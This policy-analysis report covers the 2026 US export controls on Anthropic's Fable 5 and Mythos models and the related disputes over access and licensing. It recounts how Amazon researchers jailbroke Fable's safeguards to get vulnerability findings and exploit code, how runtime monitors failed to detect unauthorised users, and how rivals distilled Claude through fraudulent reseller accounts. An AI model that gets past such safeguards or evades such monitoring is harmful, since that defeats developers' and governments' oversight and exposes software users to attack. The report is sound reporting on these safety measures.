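Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells its models through Amazon's cloud. Amazon also supplied the finding that led to the order. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report for Reuters that, according to Anthropic, Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

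How the finding reached the White House is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns there before Lutnick sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, declined to confirm or deny this at a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) mentions warnings from other companies as well as Amazon.

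The two sides disagreed about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to former White House AI czar David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. An official likewise told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

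Anthropic did not mention such a request in its June 12 statement. It wrote that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company might well refuse to withdraw a flagship product over evidence it considered trivial.

Anthropic later tested its claim that the finding was trivial. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak reached only into the safety margin, and taking Fable offline did not keep these capabilities from an attacker who could use one of the other models. Anthropic had a lot to gain from this result, but it named the models,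 which makes the claim easier to check.

There was still a reasonable case for caution. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only safeguards separated Fable's users from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale. A small flaw in those safeguards could have been an early sign of a larger one. Amazon also stood to lose money if Anthropic's models went offline, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning as an attack by a rival. These points don't explain why similar findings from other models did not lead to similar letters. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to send any.

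Only the government could stop all sales of Fable at once. If Amazon had refused to sell it through its own cloud, customers could still have bought it from Anthropic or another cloud provider.

### Access returns, with conditions

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on June 15, and intense daily talks followed. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his second letter. According to Semafor, the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated at having to wait for decisions from Washington.

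In the second letter, Lutnick avoided the need for nationality checks by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his condition that he could change the list of approved organisations "at any time". Anthropic had previously chosen its Mythos partners itself, but a government official now had a say over each customer. The controls on Fable stayed in place.

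Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases, and that blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

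Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the order. According to Sobhan, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic described its promises in more detail in its announcement of Fable's return:

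- Government partners will get early access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its reports on threats before publishing them.
- Anthropic will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
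- Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for the industry.

The dispute about one jailbreak had led Anthropic to make promises about models that did not yet exist. It is hard to know how many it would have made anyway. The company had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. But he also wanted independent assessments and protection against political favouritism, and the June letter provided neither.

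### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce's authority depended on several legal premises, and lawyers have challenged each of them.

The first premise is that an AI model is a controlled technology. A model's weights are the easiest part to fit into export law, because anyone who has them can run the model. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, which Mayer Brown describes as a first. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

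Commerce also had to treat use of the model as a transfer of it. Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract. Her question goes to Anthropic's computers and an answer comes back, but she never receives the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. BIS had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June.

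Congress seemed to share that view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why access should count as an export, but two plausible arguments support his position. One concerns distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others of extracting capabilities this way. If enough access lets someone reproduce much of a model, providing that access begins to resemble transferring the model.

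The essay in Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the situation to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can hardly read. An expert can, with much effort, recover source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the chance that a rival could distil a model should not turn ordinary use of it into an export.

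The other argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that instructions for a cyberattack might themselves be controlled technology, since they could be information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools. A user plainly receives the answer, so this argument avoids the problem of what counts as a release. But it would support controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted every use of the models. Under this argument, he could justify blocking the lawyer's contract summary only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to distinguish her request from an attacker's, so the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

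The order had a stronger legal basis as applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, because giving them the weights probably counts as a release of technology. But enforcing it against them could have cut off some of the people best able to repair the safeguards from the model.

The rule on military intelligence also covers only particular countries, while the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians and Japanese. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner because of that concern.

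### Whether one private letter was enough

An is-informed letter takes effect without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. This helps in an emergency, because a public proposal to restrict a dangerous model would give attackers weeks to use it. The letter also lets the government impose a rule on one company without stating a standard that applies to its competitors.

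Four members of the House, two from each party, asked about this in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They pointed out that the 2018 Act requires interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip those steps.

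At the House hearing in July, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them when it sends an is-informed letter. That is a good answer about is-informed letters in general but, as S&P Global reports it, does not address the separate process for emerging technologies.

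Neither of Lutnick's two legal grounds seems to give Commerce both the speed and the breadth it needed. The regulation allows a private letter but is limited to military intelligence in certain countries. The provision on emerging technology is broader, but Congress requires Commerce to follow a process when using it.

Kessler also said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) handles such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler could still be right, since even very strong safeguards may not be enough for a very dangerous model. But the government has not published an assessment that would let others judge.

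Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, so the company regained access to the model before the court had decided whether using it was an export.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Under its main provision for developers, as described in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, rather than a civilian regulator, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

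The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to show such models to the government early. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), officials could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but the final text forbids mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

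The framework was not yet finished when OpenAI prepared to launch GPT-5.6. On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would begin with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone but changed the plan at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

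OpenAI delayed its broad launch at the government's request, without any public order. It could have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two models on a Friday evening. Kessler later made the connection explicit when he told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order.

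The pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6 suggests that officials had a wider concern about powerful models. It also weakens the suspicion among some observers that the June letter was meant to punish Anthropic again. They suspected this because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk and Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Hostility may still have been a reason for treating Anthropic more harshly.

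### Licensing in practice

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October). He had already made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress). He argues that no single step created a licence requirement, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. A company that declines to take part has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

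The main objection to Conner's argument is that the executive order does not compel developers to participate. An essay in Just Security argues that the order could not have created a mandatory permit without support from a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. Both points are about the law, whereas Conner's argument is about commercial risk. Even if a developer won in court after a year, it might have missed the months when its model was the best on the market.

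On the evidence from June and July, Conner is right about the effect, since two leading developers waited for the government's agreement before releasing a model to the public. "Licensing" may be too generous a word, because a normal licensing law would include published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already called the White House's earlier intervention over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

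Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries that a president could secretly use the same power to favour a friendly company or a political party. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. On the day it switched off its models, Anthropic similarly wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

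The framework has so far done little to answer these concerns because it is secret. The White House said it had met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November the administration was declining to produce key documents. There may be good reasons to keep a test of hacking abilities classified, but they do not obviously apply to the rules on which companies must wait and for how long.

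Anthropic has continued to release models. In September 2026 it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By December the public could buy Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Outsiders cannot tell how much the framework influenced these releases.

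## Claude Mythos Preview and its selected partners

Two months before the export order on Mythos 5, Anthropic chose to restrict an earlier model of the same class. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. Instead, about 50 organisations got access through a partner programme called Project Glasswing. By the end of the month, a few outsiders had used the model without permission, and the White House had objected to a plan to add more partners. Meanwhile, federal agencies were asking for the model, although the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

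### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

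A discovery like this can lead to a repair or an attack, depending on who makes it. Anthropic's system card for the model, a technical report on its abilities and risks, describes a test in which the model had to turn Firefox browser crashes into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then, had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, although the test left out some of Firefox's defences.

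Anthropic's own rules did not require it to withhold the model. It stated in the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The company wanted better safeguards before it offered models of this class widely, and it would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

### What the partners agreed to

Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic named 11 partners at launch, including these two, Apple, Google and the bank JPMorganChase. It did not name the other 40 or more, so outsiders could not check most of its choices.

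Partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, such as scanning their own code and open-source software or simulating attacks on their own systems. Anthropic's usage policy still applied. Anthropic also expected partners to share what they learned with one another where they could. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens.

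Partners used the model through Anthropic's API or through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic kept control over the model at runtime, which it did not have with Claude Gov.

Anthropic used that control to monitor for uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm, and for risky work with some legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits. It also monitored ordinary security tasks, such as searching for vulnerabilities. It allowed all of these requests because defenders need many of the same things as attackers. A bank's security team may want a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, and a filter strict enough to stop a criminal would probably stop the bank too.

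The programme therefore depended heavily on vetting. The model's live filters had been set to only observe, so they would not block requests from anyone who got access without being vetted.

### Unauthorised use from launch day

A few people reportedly got access that way on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, on April 21. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary of the Bloomberg report, a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg also reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

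Anthropic first said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". By April 28 it had reported that the access had been revoked and that it knew of no other problems, according to CAL-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre. By reporting the revocation, Anthropic in effect confirmed that somebody had gained access. It did not confirm Bloomberg's reporting that the access began on launch day, that the group used the model regularly or that its purposes were harmless.

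The word "leaked" in the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article could mislead. The group reportedly used the model on someone else's servers. There is no report that it obtained the weights, which Anthropic could not have taken back.

Revocation worked, but Anthropic seems not to have detected the group itself, since neither of its statements suggests that it noticed the group before Bloomberg did. Its monitors looked for cyber misuse, and the group reportedly avoided cybersecurity, so they may have had little to flag. Such monitoring would not distinguish an unauthorised user's harmless requests from anyone else's.

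### The White House objection

Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, for a total of around 120. On April 29, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. That evening, an administration official confirmed to Bloomberg that officials had told Anthropic they disagreed with it (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

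AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, citing the Journal, reports that the officials had two reasons. They were worried about security, which was understandable a week after the news of the unauthorised access. They were also worried about computing capacity, because new partners might slow the model down for government users. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the White House, among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to come online.

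Concern about capacity is a weak reason for a government veto. A government may reasonably want reliable service from a supplier, but it can normally pay for reserved capacity. Here, officials were asking Anthropic to keep a defensive tool from other organisations partly to protect the government's own access. Anthropic denied that there was a shortage. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was discussing additional partners with the government.

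None of these reports mentions a formal order or a law that would have stopped Anthropic from going ahead, but officials' private objection was enough to stop an expansion for about five weeks. On June 2, the company announced about 150 new partners after "several weeks of close collaboration" with the US government and others, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic might have needed some of that time anyway, for instance to set security requirements for new partners. But it had been ready to propose 70 organisations in April. It also had strong reasons to avoid a second dispute with the government, since it was suing over the supply chain designation and the White House was considering ways to bring it back into government work.

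The eventual expansion was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed, which suggests that officials cared more about having a say over the programme than about keeping it small. The larger size also casts doubt on the concern about capacity, unless Anthropic obtained a great deal of computing power in May. President Trump signed his executive order on advanced AI on the same day as the expansion. The order's voluntary framework for early access gives officials a regular opportunity to raise similar objections.

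### Agencies that wanted the model

Officials who opposed giving Mythos to more companies also wanted more government agencies to have it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that in mid-April, agencies were asking the Office of Management and Budget whether they could use the model, and the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that "every agency except War wants to" use the model. The Department of Energy, for example, worried about attacks on the power grid and had little stake in a dispute about autonomous weapons.

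The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, already had the model as one of Glasswing's unnamed members, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One source said others in the Department were using it too. Emil Michael, who had written the memo behind Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, told CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment", DW reported.

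Michael's distinction is hard to reconcile with the government's argument in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. If that was a serious danger, it applied to Mythos as much as to any other Claude model, and perhaps more, since users were using Mythos on their most sensitive systems.

*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes how US intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic through Glasswing to test those systems. The model identified vulnerabilities within hours, which explains why agencies wanted it. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official who spoke to Finley cautioned that finding a flaw that quickly does not mean exploiting it.

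The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still had no access to the model on April 21, even though it helps protect banks and power plants, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether its troubles were the reason. The NSA, which also conducts offensive operations, did have access, though Axios could not find out how it was using the model. Anthropic's rule that the model be used only for defence is difficult to check with such a partner, because an exploit for testing the agency's own network may look just like one for attacking someone else's.

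By late April, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. One source called it a way to "save face and bring em back in". Anthropic had not accepted the "all lawful uses" clause that had led to the designation, but agencies badly wanted its model, which gave the company bargaining power that its arguments had not.

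### Access for foreign governments

Britain got in early. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute.

The European Union had to wait much longer for access. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The US issued its export order on Mythos 5 less than two weeks later. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA was cut off, while some early testers, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview.

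The US lifted its controls on June 30, but ENISA's access became public only on September 10, when AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency was testing Mythos 5. The export order alone cannot explain the last ten weeks of the wait. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes five months of negotiations, so the talks began well before the order.

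Control over who got a Mythos model therefore shifted several times in 2026. Anthropic chose the first partners, consulted the government about the next group, and, while the export order applied, needed a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5. ENISA could be an approved partner in early June and excluded by mid-month without having done anything wrong.

### Whether the head start was worth the exposure

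Anthropic's main argument for the programme is that it gave defenders time. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without adequate safeguards. If a partner repairs a flaw before then, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update.

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious, or nearly as serious, as the model had estimated.

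Repairs were much slower. By May 22, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The count came early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, and it probably missed some patches. Even so, the benefit of finding flaws early depends on volunteers having time to fix them. Until they do, anyone who stole the list of confirmed flaws could use it to plan attacks.

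The most direct objection to limiting access to 50 organisations is that each one can have many users. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic has to trust the partners' employees and contractors, whom it has never met. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was that an online group had done so.

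The known breach supports his general point in a slightly different way. It came through a vendor that worked for Anthropic, so neither a shorter list of partners nor the new security requirements for partners would necessarily have prevented it. Developers that vet their customers also need to vet their suppliers just as carefully.

Others doubted that the model was special enough to need such treatment. More than 100 security experts who asked the government in June to lift the export order wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to Finley's Associated Press story. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Both judgments can be right, because other models may have caught up between April and June. David Solomon, the chief executive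 of Goldman Sachs, which was testing Mythos, said at an economic event in June that open-source models can quickly do the same things, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). He therefore stressed the need for guardrails, and also wanted companies to share information about the models more broadly.

The programme was probably worth its risks in its first months. Partners fixed flaws in software that billions of people use, and the one known breach led to no reported attack. The case for it weakens as more partners join. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, and it could not vet that many the way it vetted the first 50.

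### From a partner list to applications

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered sufficient. Anthropic may have nearly finished the safeguards by June 2, but outsiders had no agreed standard for checking whether they were sufficient.

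On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for access to its models with fewer blocking filters. The programme now has three tiers for different kinds of work, and each includes Mythos 5.1. Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one of these tiers, Specialized Access. Organisations that would probably not have been invited in April, such as a small hospital supplier, can now apply, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

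OpenAI's clearest parallel was its restricted launch of GPT-5.6 in June, two months after Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But OpenAI restricted its model only briefly and at the government's request, while Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview and never offered it to the public.

By September, ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alongside Mythos 5, according to BDM. A defender that waits months for one developer's approval may therefore be able to get a similar model from another. Attackers can try the same thing, and one developer's partner list won't stop them if a competitor screens customers less carefully.

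## OpenAI and Anthropic models sold through clouds and resellers

A customer that a developer refuses may still get the same model from another seller that chooses its own customers. In June 2023 Microsoft, an authorised seller with its own contract, began selling OpenAI's GPT-4 to US government agencies, including military ones, while OpenAI's usage policy banned military use. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese AI companies, which it refuses to sell to, had sent Claude well over a hundred million prompts through fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resellers.

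### Whose contract the customer signs

A cloud company that sells a developer's model usually runs a copy on its own computers. It may sell access entirely under its own contract, so the developer never deals with the customer, or it may also require customers to accept the developer's rules. An unauthorised reseller opens accounts with the developer or a cloud company and charges other people to use them, so it doesn't need a copy of the model.

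Microsoft sold OpenAI's models under its own contract through Azure, its cloud service. According to Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* (2023), federal, state and local agencies had to apply to Microsoft for approval to use the government version. Their prompts went from Microsoft's separate government cloud to its commercial cloud, where the models ran. Microsoft mentioned no role for OpenAI in approving customers or reading their prompts.

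Microsoft also decided how much to record. Customers that met extra criteria and declared what they would use the models for could ask Microsoft to change the content filters or stop logging. If it agreed to stop logging, it stored none of the customer's prompts or the models' answers. Microsoft recommended that government customers apply to have logging turned off, so that no log of their requests would remain in the commercial cloud. An agency may have good reasons to want this, since a prompt about a secret investigation is sensitive. But Microsoft might then know little more than OpenAI about how the agency used GPT-4.

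A police force that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, or through Google's cloud still has to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but its compliance is harder to check. As of 2025, Amazon ran Bedrock's copies of Claude in accounts that Anthropic could not enter and did not show Anthropic the customers' prompts. Google relayed Anthropic's recommendation that customers keep a 30-day log of their prompts and answers, but a customer planning to break the rules had little reason to turn on logging.

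The three clouds therefore differed more in whose rules applied than in who could monitor customers. On each, the cloud company was better placed than the developer to identify a customer and close its account. A developer's strongest power was to withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but that is too drastic a response to one suspicious customer.

Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains have developed with little shared planning, which has led to an assumption that each participant bears minimal responsibility. The Pentagon's early access to OpenAI's models fits that description well.

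### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The Intercept thought this wording would rule out any official use by the Department of Defense. It could also be read more generously as covering only dangerous activities, which would let an officer use ChatGPT to process purchase orders. As the Pentagon's interest grew in 2023, OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban.

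When Microsoft opened its government service in June 2023, the Department of Defense was already a customer of its government cloud. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reports that an official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which gathers and shares military research, confirmed that the centre would experiment with OpenAI's models through Azure. At least one part of the Pentagon was therefore preparing to use the models seven months before OpenAI lifted its ban. The Intercept (2024) also reports that Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023.

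In October 2023, Microsoft proposed a military use for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, in a presentation at a training seminar that the US Space Force hosted in Los Angeles. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) describes the slides, which listed "common" federal uses of OpenAI's tools. One was using DALL-E to make pictures for training battle management systems, the software that helps commanders follow a fight and coordinate artillery and airstrikes. Artificial pictures of landing strips or tank columns might help such software recognise real ones.

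Microsoft told The Intercept that this was only a potential use and had not begun, but did not explain why its slide had called the use common. The public evidence shows that Microsoft offered OpenAI's language models to military customers while the ban was in force, that one military office planned to try them, and that Microsoft suggested a battlefield use for DALL-E. There is no evidence that anyone used DALL-E that way.

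Microsoft said that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a contract with Microsoft. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeous said that OpenAI's policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. She added that OpenAI had taken no part in the pitch and had sold nothing to the Department of Defense. Both accounts could be true, because Microsoft could give the Pentagon access to OpenAI's tools without OpenAI selling it anything.

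Bourgeous also said OpenAI had "no evidence" that anyone had used its models in this way. A company that never receives a customer's prompts could truthfully say this even if the customer had done so. However, OpenAI almost certainly knew of the military's interest, because it gave its own presentation at the same seminar.

If Microsoft was right about its contracts, a military office that OpenAI's policy seemed to exclude could bypass the ban, without tricking OpenAI, by getting GPT-4 from Microsoft. The ban formally remained in place, but OpenAI had presumably agreed to let Microsoft, its largest investor, sell the models on Microsoft's terms. It had therefore already given up the power to refuse Microsoft's customers when the first military one applied.

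Letting the seller's rules govern has some advantages. A government customer gets one contract and one company to hold responsible. Microsoft also vetted its customers and has since enforced its own terms against an Israeli military unit. But anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would have concluded that the company kept its models away from armed forces, which was apparently untrue for models sold through Azure.

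OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" in a rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. It kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in the safety of autonomous systems, thought the new policy emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law over safety. The Pentagon later pressed Anthropic to accept a purely legal standard.

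No public evidence shows that the Pentagon or Microsoft forced OpenAI to change its policy, so the change should not be called an override. But by then the ban was mainly keeping OpenAI itself out of a market that Microsoft already served.

That market grew quickly. The Intercept reported that in 2024 the US military's Africa Command described Azure, with its OpenAI tools, as the only cloud that could meet its needs. Microsoft (2025) announced in April 2025 that its OpenAI service was authorised for every level of classified US government data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that ChatGPT is now available on a secure Pentagon platform, alongside Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

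### Bans on customers from China

OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse customers because of their location. In 2024 OpenAI blocked direct access to its API from China, but Microsoft's cloud customers there could reportedly still use OpenAI models such as GPT-4 through Azure. OpenAI's stricter policy again did not bind the other seller.

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would pass any check based on location alone. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore barred companies majority-owned by entities in regions it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason for refusing Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

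Ownership is harder to check than location, because a network address or payment card gives some indication of where a customer is but not of who owns it. When the customer buys through a cloud company or a reseller, Anthropic may not have the address or card details either.

The rule also excludes many people with harmless purposes. In its September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic says it examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic argues that in some fields, such as virology, the same question can be part of work on a vaccine or a weapon, so a developer has to consider who is asking. That argument is stronger support for checking who virologists are than for refusing a Singaporean firm that wants help with its accounts.

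### Resold accounts and distillation

Some Chinese AI companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic objects to competitors doing it covertly, on a large scale and without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million prompts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of the traffic came through other companies' clouds rather than Anthropic's own API.

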